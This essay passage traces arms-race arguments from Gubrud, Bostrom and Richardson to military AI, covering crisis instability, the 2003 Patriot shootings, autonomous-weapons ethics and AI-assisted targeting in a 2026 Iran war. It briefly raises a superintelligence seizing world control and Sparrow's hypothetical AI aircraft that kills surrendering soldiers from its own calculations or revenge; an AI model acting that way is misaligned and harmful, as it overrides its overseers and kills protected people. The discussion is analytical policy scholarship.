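Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, brought the argument to readers with no particular interest in military affairs. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Most of that entry is about malicious people releasing self-copying machines, but it also cites Gubrud on the danger of an arms race between states.

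Bostrom distinguished two kinds of instability. In arms race instability, each competitor has a dominant incentive to build more weapons, which leads to a runaway race. In crisis instability, each has a dominant incentive to strike first. An option is dominant if it is the best one whatever the other side does. Gubrud had used both terms, which come from Cold War strategy, but his definitions required only that racing ahead or moving first bring a significant advantage.

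Bostrom applied both terms to nanotechnology, and he presented the argument as someone else's, with phrases such as "on this view". Further down his list, he gave superintelligence its own entry, where he described the danger that its builders might give it the wrong goals. That entry does not mention an arms race, so citing the paper as an early prediction of an AI arms race would be a mistake.

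Bostrom's main addition was that a war between two countries with assemblers might kill everyone. He noted that people had predicted the nuclear arms race without preventing it. Like Gubrud, he called for an "integrated international security system". He also wanted defensive technologies to come before offensive ones. But as a last resort, he would have allowed a coalition to attack a country that developed assemblers and refused regulation. A government that expected such an attack would have good reason to hide its programme and arm early, which is what Gubrud feared.

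People who worried about nanotechnology continued to make the argument. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) wrote that peace had depended on nuclear deterrence and trade, and that molecular manufacturing threatened both. He expected more countries to have the new weapons than had nuclear ones, and thought governments would find it nearly impossible to know what their neighbours could produce the next month. He conceded that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to attack early.

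### When a race settles and when it runs away

The idea that two countries can drive each other to arm is much older than nanotechnology. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put it into a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while α and β measure how much the burden of its own arms holds each country back. The grievances g and h push each country to arm even if the other has no arms, and they can be negative if a country is content. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives αβ > kl as the condition for a race to settle down, which means the burden has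 to outweigh the reaction.

In an example with invented numbers, two identical countries start with no arms. Both grievances are 5, both burdens are 1, and time is in years. The example has two cases, which differ only in how strongly each country reacts to the other. The reaction is weak in the first case (k and l are 0.5) and strong in the second (k and l are 1.5).

| Year | Arms of each country, weak reaction | Arms of each country, strong reaction |
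|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

With the weak reaction, both countries level off at 10. With the strong one, they never level off.

Two countries can race even when they are content with each other. Suppose the reaction is still strong, but both grievances are −5, so that neither country has any quarrel with the other. Both disarm completely in under five years if each starts with 9 units of arms, but if each starts with 11, each has about 158 after ten years. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, and this case shows how that could be true.

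He tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The equations fit the figures closely, since the amount above about £195 million roughly doubled every year, as it would in a runaway race.

But that test used only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers. Later researchers have found only limited evidence of countries following equations like these for long. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962, but the pattern apparently broke down after 1997, around the time both went nuclear. Richardson himself, in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), called his treatment a caricature and counted only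 three great arms races in history, too few for statistics.

The equations still help clarify Gubrud's claim. If assemblers made weapons almost free, α and β would fall to nearly zero, and even a slight reaction to the other side would then be enough for a runaway race. The equations do not show that the race would end in war. Smith notes that it could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. Cheap weapons, however, would make it less likely that a race would end that way, without fighting.

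### When striking first pays

Whether a crisis turns into a war depends on what each side expects to gain or lose by waiting. Suppose countries A and B can each wait or strike. The numbers in this illustration are again invented. They show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking back at once and 0 by waiting. A should therefore strike in either case, and so should B. The result is crisis instability in Bostrom's sense, with each side getting 1 when both could have had 3 by waiting.

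The weak point of this example is the 4, which means that a successful surprise attack is better than peace. Few governments with anything to lose would believe that. Changing both 4s to 2 makes peace the best outcome for both sides. A should now wait if it is sure that B will wait. But if A thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that B is about to strike, A does better to strike first.

This second version is closer to how Cold War strategists thought about the problem. Schelling (1958) asks in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether mutual fear could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. A fears that B will attack, B knows this and fears that A will attack out of fear, and a small initial worry may grow. Jervis compares states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt, who all eat well if they work together but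 each have a reason to desert if the others might.

Technology changes these payoffs. If a surprise attack becomes nearly painless for the attacker, so that it is worth 2.8 instead of 2, A should strike once it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that B will. Gubrud's crowded oceans and orbits would have this effect. Secure nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If the victim can always retaliate, a surprise attack is about as bad for the attacker as a war that both sides start at once. If every outcome that includes a strike is worth 1, waiting is never the worse choice.

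### How much carries over to AI

AI has advanced much further than molecular manufacturing since 1997, so it matters how much of Gubrud's argument works without assemblers.

Robots could not double every fifteen minutes, because building them takes metal, motors, chips and a factory. A country that starts an hour late is only an hour behind, which hardly matters. Anyone can copy software in minutes, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and Gubrud himself noted that manufacturing would limit the number of copies. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, a country would still have to build the factories and train its forces to use it. A race in robots would probably look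 more like the naval race before 1914, with months or years between moves, and the cost would slow it further.

The crowded-oceans scenario also depends on assemblers, at least in its extreme form. AI can get more information from sensor readings, but somebody still has to build the sensors and put them in the water. Ordinary factories could hardly produce enough drones to fill the Pacific, but they could produce enough to crowd a border or a narrow strait, where the side that struck first might well have an advantage.

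Software is a closer parallel. A program that an enemy has planted in a military network is already in position and can act in seconds. The victim may not know whether the program is there to spy or to begin an attack. Gubrud expected his insect-sized devices to cause the same confusion. Fearon suggests that this could make war slightly less likely, because a general who is unsure whether the army's own systems are compromised will hesitate to start anything complicated. This effect depends on both sides being about equally unsure. Fearon concedes that a country able to clean its own networks and disable its rival's could gain a great deal, at least for a while.

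The argument about secrecy applies well to AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, points out that AI progress happens in data, code and private computing clusters, where outsiders can barely assess it. Gubrud's claim about human limits applies completely, since it was already about AI. Armies that need fewer engineers, analysts and soldiers have fewer people who can slow things down or refuse.

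Gubrud evidently thought the argument still held. After the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, he asked in *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?* how to avoid "a global robot arms race" and supported a treaty to ban such weapons. That short statement does not mention assemblers, and it more or less assumes the dangers of a robot arms race, which he had tried to derive in his 1997 paper.

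### Nuclear deterrence might survive

Fearon gives the most direct answer to the 1997 paper, though he does not name it. He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence, and that AGI or superintelligence is unlikely to provide either.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a rehearsal under real conditions. The defender could make the strike harder with cheap decoys. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs in by other routes. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. Even North Korea, with 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule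 economy, is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the first country with AGI could conquer the others. It works less well against Gubrud, who had also predicted that threatened states would build more warheads and hide them better. He thought nanotechnology would eventually let the attacker win, while Fearon thinks the defender has too many options. Fearon's view looks more likely without assemblers, which would have supplied most of the shelters, interceptors and tiny sabotage devices.

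But Fearon accepts that the effort to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as costly. He doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike, and worries more about two governments in a severe crisis that each fear the other is about to attack. This is Schelling's problem again, and it depends on what governments believe. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, warn that a state might attack because it thinks, even wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

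### One side might stay ahead

The arms race Gubrud describes requires two or more rivals of roughly equal strength. If one country got far ahead and stayed there, the others might give up.

Gubrud thought that a country in the lead would have a few years at most to decide whether to impose its will on the world, and that democratic politicians would probably lack the nerve. AI makes a larger lead easier to imagine. Bostrom suggested that if superintelligence arose suddenly, the small group that controlled it might be able to take over the world. That would end any arms race, but he listed it among the existential risks because the new rulers might have terrible values and nobody could remove them.

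A lead also has to be protected from theft. Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading AI companies were far from able to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. If so, other countries will not be far behind, and a shortage of computing power will be their main constraint.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Fearon's. If nuclear deterrence survives, a lead in AI does not let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival has little reason to give up. If the lead is big enough to overcome nuclear weapons, the rival's last chance to act is before the leader finishes. The years when one side is pulling ahead could then be more dangerous than a race between equals.

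### Better information might calm a crisis

Kreps argues that uncertainty causes more trouble than powerful technology does. She thinks most crises escalate because governments misread each other. AGI could help them forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and rivals who used similar forecasting tools might share some expectations. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster race could be safer, as long as governments can see roughly how far the others have got.

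Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and that AI systems could mislead governments that trust them too much. Fearon is sceptical about forecasts of this kind. There have been no wars between countries with AGI to test them against, so good forecasts would be very hard to tell from misleading ones.

The effect also depends on what the information is about. In the second version of the game, A waits as long as it thinks B will probably wait, so evidence that B has no plans to attack would keep the peace. Evidence about where B keeps its missiles would have the opposite effect, because it makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. In the first version, where striking is the better choice whatever B does, even perfect knowledge of B's intentions would not persuade A to wait.

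## The view that speed would push people out of military decisions

In Gubrud's scenario, frightened governments decide to arm, and they could in principle decide to stop. Thomas Adams, a retired lieutenant colonel who had specialised in military intelligence, came to doubt that people would keep making the important decisions at all. He had predicted in 2000 that centralised command would break down. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that weapons were becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for anyone to direct, and that control would pass to machines without anybody having chosen it. He was writing about military AI and robotics already in development, and his argument does not depend on AGI.

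### How control slips away

Adams borrowed the term "human space" from the writer Robert J. Bunker for the battlefield that people can see and hear. For most of history, all fighting happened there. Armies began to leave it when radar let crews shoot at enemies who appeared only as green shapes on a screen. Cruise missiles then flew missions that had once needed a pilot. Phalanx, the Navy's automatic gun for defending ships against missiles, could check whether it had hit its target. By 2001 engineers were working on munitions that would find and attack ground targets by themselves.

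Competition drives this because each improvement in attack takes time away from the defender. An attacker who wants to get past a ship's defences can build a faster missile, or a smaller one that radar picks up later, or simply fire more of them. Suppose an officer on the ship needs ten seconds to approve each shot. With invented numbers:

| Missile | Distance when detected | Speed | Time to impact | Shots the officer can approve |
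|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 seconds | 6 |
| Faster | 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 seconds | 2 |
| Smaller | 5 km | 300 m/s | 17 seconds | 1 |

Even against ordinary missiles, an attacker who fires seven at once gets one through. Training might halve the ten seconds the officer takes, but the attacker can then fire twice as many missiles, so the obvious answer is to let the computer fire.

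Data overload also weakens human control. An army that finds its enemy first can usually shoot first, so both sides keep buying sensors, which produce more data than staff can read. The staff come to see mainly the reports that software has ranked highly. They still give the orders, but they choose from a list the software made. Adams expected weapons to operate "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". Even an officer who approves every attack may not be intervening meaningfully, because he or she may lack the time or information to refuse one.

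Machines could come to run a war without any general deciding that they should. One person might allow a missile-defence battery to fire automatically, and another might buy a program to rank reports. Both decisions are sensible, and an army that refuses to make them may lose to one that doesn't.

The argument is most convincing when the enemy determines how much time there is to respond, as with incoming missiles. It is much weaker for targets such as bridges and barracks, which can be attacked a day later. It also assumes that the machine's quick decisions are good enough to be useful. If a weapon reacts within a second and destroys one of its own side's aircraft, its owner has a reason to slow it down, and American forces faced that problem within two years.

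### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main missile-defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers assess whether an object on the radar is hostile and what type of missile it might be, then show the operators an icon. The system also sends friendly aircraft a coded signal that prompts them to identify themselves.

Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first, on 23 March 2003, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

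Patriot's software had misclassified friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported that the procedure for firing was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Operators could still hold fire, but they had to overrule the software to do so. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

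The board thought this way of working would suit a heavy missile attack. Iraq, however, fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even an extremely accurate system can be dangerous to trust. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile just once in every 10,000 flights (a hypothetical rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

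Speed was one of several problems. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other air defences, so a crew could be isolated. The Register reported that the British defence ministry blamed an identification failure and inexperienced American soldiers who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Tornado had also reportedly failed to return through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

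Adams was right about how speed would push people out of the decision to fire. Designers had automated that decision because missiles are fast, and soldiers went along with the machine even when there was no heavy missile attack. The automation also worked as intended, since the board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth. But the board recommended giving operators more control, even though it expected future wars to be harder on them. Armies can evidently return control to people, or at least try to, when the victims are their own pilots.

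### Sharkey's warning

American forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq. According to Brookings, they had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, began warning of a race to build autonomous weapons. Slashdot's *Killer Military Robot Arms Race Underway?* reported the warning early the next year. Sharkey saw the first steps towards "an international robot arms race", and thought that terrorists might soon use robots in place of suicide bombers. He said that a person still made every decision to use lethal force, but that American plans would change this.

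He slightly overstated how much control people still had. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Phalanx, Patriot and the Harpy, a drone that waits in the air for a target, can all attack without a person triggering each shot, and that such weapons have existed for decades. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* calls systems like Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous, because they fire at objects rather than people and only within narrow preset limits. The distinction is useful, but weapons meant for objects can still kill people, as when a system built to shoot down missiles killed the Tornado's crew.

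Sharkey had better evidence about the future. Scientific American reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010, and wanted more autonomy partly to free soldiers from having to watch the robots. In November 2007 a driverless Chevrolet Tahoe won DARPA's next race by covering 60 miles of urban streets in four hours. Two years earlier, DARPA had called driving in towns an unsolved problem. Sharkey thought it realistic to let vehicles deliver supplies unsupervised, but he worried about giving such machines permission to kill.

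Sharkey was forecasting what other countries would do once they saw the robots work. The use of robots in Iraq did not yet amount to a race between states, since the insurgents had nothing comparable.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, observed in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a robot that has to radio for permission to fire is slower than one that doesn't, and that an enemy can jam the radio. Once one country has weapons that work without human oversight, every other country therefore has a strong incentive to build them too. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, the manager was quick to insist that a person would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubted it would last, because the military reasons for building the robots were also reasons to let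 them choose their targets.

Saxon, writing later for the US Army War College, makes the same case and warns that machines that wait for people could be "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed". He concedes that this is an assumption, though he thinks it is a good one. It probably holds best for fights between machines in the air, and it has little bearing on slower kinds of war.

### Who is responsible?

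Sparrow's main question was who should answer for a crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, an act for which a human pilot would face a war crimes charge. The aircraft's sensors and orders are not at fault. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed.

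It seems unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and who could neither predict nor control the choices of a machine that learns from experience. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer knew the risks, but punishing the officer becomes less fair the more the machine chooses for itself. Armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose where to land. Nobody can punish the machine itself unless it can suffer. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, Sparrow adds, losing it would be as bad as losing a human soldier, so sending it into battle would no longer spare anyone.

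He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make real decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be blamed for them.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the chain of command already solves the problem, because it can distribute responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Another reply is that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. American legislators have taken a similar approach. Duncan, in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reports that a 2026 Senate defence bill directed the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while leaving human commanders responsible for the use of force.

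Sparrow would say that this finds someone to punish without showing that they deserve it. That objection is strong for machines with goals of their own, which he mostly had in mind. It is much weaker for Patriot, and he accepted that existing weapons were morally similar to artillery. His more practical point is about machines that only advise. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot who fires is to blame.

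### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. Ferguson (2025) calls him a prominent supporter of the view that autonomous machines could behave "more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers". People shoot too early when they are frightened and take revenge when they are angry. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure, and it need not be built with a desire for revenge like the one in Sparrow's example.

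Human Rights Watch (2016), which was campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons while governments held talks on them, answered that the laws of war require judgement. The rule of distinction allows armies to attack only military targets, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could reproduce the reason and judgement these rules require. Its opponents reasonably replied that the technology would keep improving, and their argument has become stronger since 2016.

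Arkin's claim is hard to dismiss because it compares machines with human soldiers, and soldiers do commit atrocities. A machine would not need perfect judgement to do better. But obeying the law also depends on having the facts right, and a robot designed not to attack schools could still attack one if it misidentified the building.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, using the Maven Smart System to help choose its targets. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans for strikes. Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each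 strike. Arkin had hoped that machines would obey the law, but writing a legal justification is a different skill, and a well-written one might make a bad target look properly checked.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or one about every 86 seconds. People could have had longer than that to check each target, since many could work at once and prepare some of the list beforehand. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

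Maven therefore doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It is much closer to Sparrow's adviser, and to Adams's staff choosing from a list that software has ranked.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that people briefed on the inquiry still did not know who had failed to verify the data. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the known details come from officials who talked to reporters.

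The original mistake came from an outdated record, not from speed, and planners working from paper files could have made it too. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on an investigation by Bloomberg, says that walls separated the two by about 2017 and that satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military seven years later.

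Speed affected the chances of catching the outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, also from Bloomberg, that the government's order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the targeting software, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives "expediency" as the reason officials ignored them.

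People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. Former military officials quoted by Military Times said the fault was human, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. Officials close to the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

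These accounts are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as military, and a person could then have approved it because Maven recommended it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. The accounts of the warnings are the hardest to reconcile. If the software did issue warnings to check again and officials ignored them, it worked better than the people using it. If officials expected Maven to detect the problem and it didn't, they had misunderstood what it did. Both may have happened, since the warnings and the missing check could have been in different parts of the system.

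Better image recognition would probably not have saved the school either. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, which is a good reason to have people check its results. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, thought the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given. He thought the main problem was how close the school was to the naval buildings.

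Minab therefore supports only part of what Adams said. Officers relied on a ranked list that they could not, or at least did not, check properly. But they did not have to hurry to keep up with an Iranian machine. Patriot's crews had to allow for missiles that could arrive within minutes, whereas the school was a fixed building. An opening attack may have to be fast to destroy weapons before the enemy can use them, but that is hardly a reason to hit every building on the list on the first day. The same pressure to strike first creates crisis instability. The software made such a large attack easier to prepare, but people decided how fast to go and how many checks to skip.

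After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board wanted more human control. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reported that after Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures but also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir built tools to look for errors that human reviewers had missed. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancies to a person. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab school, which had its own website. But some officers had already assumed that Maven was doing these checks, and a tool that does them will give people another reason to stop checking targets themselves.

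## Give the technology up, or build it safely first

Adams feared that soldiers would hand their decisions to machines one sensible step at a time. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems had read a similar argument about society as a whole. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and receiving part of Kurzweil's next book. One passage imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until nobody could run the system without them and switching them off would be suicidal. Joy then found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

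Joy's April 2000 article in the magazine Wired proposed that humanity give up developing certain dangerous technologies, an idea he called relinquishment. Several of his critics agreed about the dangers but thought nobody could stop the technologies, and some concluded that careful people should build them first.

### What Joy feared

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Someone might engineer a plague that killed only certain people. Tiny self-copying machines might spread like pollen and destroy the living world, a danger nanotechnologists called the "gray goo" problem. Robotics, in which he included AI, might produce an intelligent machine by about 2030, when he expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought it would then be a small step to robots that made improved copies of themselves and replaced people.

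All three technologies can copy themselves. As he put it, "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He also thought that small groups, or even individuals, could make them, because they would need knowledge rather than rare materials or large factories. This has proved half right for AI. Building the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, but anyone who gets hold of a finished program can copy it.

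Joy's article hardly mentions military AI. Its robots are mostly commercial products that get out of control. But Joy could easily imagine an arms race over all three technologies, and he called this "perhaps the greatest risk" because such a race is very hard to end once it begins.

### The atomic scientists

Joy's main historical evidence was the making of the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos began work because Hitler might get a bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to form, ought to know that such weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project more likely continued because it had built up momentum, with the first test almost ready. The physicists went ahead with that test even though they had once calculated a three-in-a-million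 chance of setting fire to the atmosphere and destroying the world.

The chance to prevent a nuclear arms race passed quickly. American officials proposed that countries hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the United Nations never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Scientists began the Pugwash conferences on arms control in 1957, about fifteen years too late in Joy's view.

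He concluded that scientists should think about control before a technology works. That seems right, but the same history is discouraging for anyone who wants an agreement. In 1946 only one country had the bomb and everybody had seen what it did, yet the plan failed. Joy himself quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it in any form.

Joy thought the new technologies would be even harder to control, because they were commercial. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, where they could keep the results secret. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons were reasonably easy to separate, and atomic tests gave off radioactivity that outsiders could measure. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were being developed "almost exclusively" by companies, for huge profits and under pressure from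 competitors. Joy overstated the role of companies in AI, since DARPA had paid for much of the American research. But the private share was growing and has since become dominant.

Unlike the race Gubrud described, which needed at least two hostile states, Joy's could happen in peacetime among companies that were not hostile to each other, and no surrender would remove the reason for it.

### What relinquishment would require

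Joy considered defences first and rejected them. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested a kind of immune system that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it might attack the living world instead. He thought the only realistic choice was to limit research itself.

His model was biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally because they were very hard to develop but easy to copy, so American research would eventually have armed terrorists and hostile states. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons in 1993.

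To enforce something similar for the new technologies, inspectors would have to check private companies on an unprecedented scale, examining computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would need new legal protection for the secrets that inspectors saw, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so harmed them greatly.

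Joy never specified which research should stop. He acknowledged that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. An inspector who finds a tank of anthrax knows roughly what it is for, but in AI the forbidden and legitimate work are often the same. A program that helps a factory robot to see could also help a weapon to find its target.

The biological precedent is also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The American decision to give up germ weapons was still a good one, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack even if the Soviet Union cheated. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will not feel safe giving it up.

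### Narrower limits

Kurzweil agreed with much of this, and wrote in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines were impossible. He and Joy differed over how much to give up. Kurzweil thought nanotechnology was inevitable because engineers in every industry were making things smaller and would eventually reach the nanoscale, so there was no single project to cancel. He argued that a country that dropped out would be committing "economic suicide", and that a broad ban would drive the research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. A ban would also mean, he said, telling people with cancer that their treatments had been too risky to develop.

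Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would give up particular designs, such as machines able to copy themselves in the wild. They could also build machines that had to fetch their copying instructions from a central computer, which would withhold them if something went wrong. Regulators would oversee the work, and police would use computers to watch for misuse. For reassurance, he pointed to computer viruses, whose harm he thought was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks.

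These proposals are practical, and an inspector could check at least some of the designs. But Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained limits all concern nanotechnology, and he offered no equivalent for AI. The comparison with viruses is not very comforting either, because people learned to fight viruses by suffering attacks and repairing the damage. Kurzweil answered that a deadlier threat would provoke a much stronger response. That is probably true, but it could still come too late.

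The founders of the Extropian movement gave a more combative reply. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) objected that careless or hostile developers would ignore even Kurzweil's narrow limits. It argued that open societies should therefore speed up, since only the most advanced knowledge could protect them, and that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". The article presents this as self-defence, but a rival government would have trouble telling it apart from a bid for supremacy, which is how a security dilemma starts.

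### Brakes outside the laboratory

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, rejected the assumption, shared by Joy and his technological critics, that technology follows its own path and society can only watch. They called this tunnel vision. In 1940 a physicist predicted that nuclear power would run homes and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would run the car. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Engineering problems, costs, protests and regulators had all got in the way.

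Brown and Duguid's best example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European campaigners went to court, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and shoppers refused to buy the products. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the corn got into the food supply. Joy had written that the world was heading into the new century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he had overlooked courts, professional bodies, government agencies and public opinion, which had all slowed technologies before. They also thought society could invent new institutions for new dangers, as Americans had done in the early 1900s and again after the atomic bomb.

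Brown and Duguid were right that people can change the course of a technology, but much of the pressure in their food example came from customers, and the public can't boycott missiles. An army may also develop its software in secret and tell the public that a rival is doing the same, so the restraints they describe are probably weakest for military AI.

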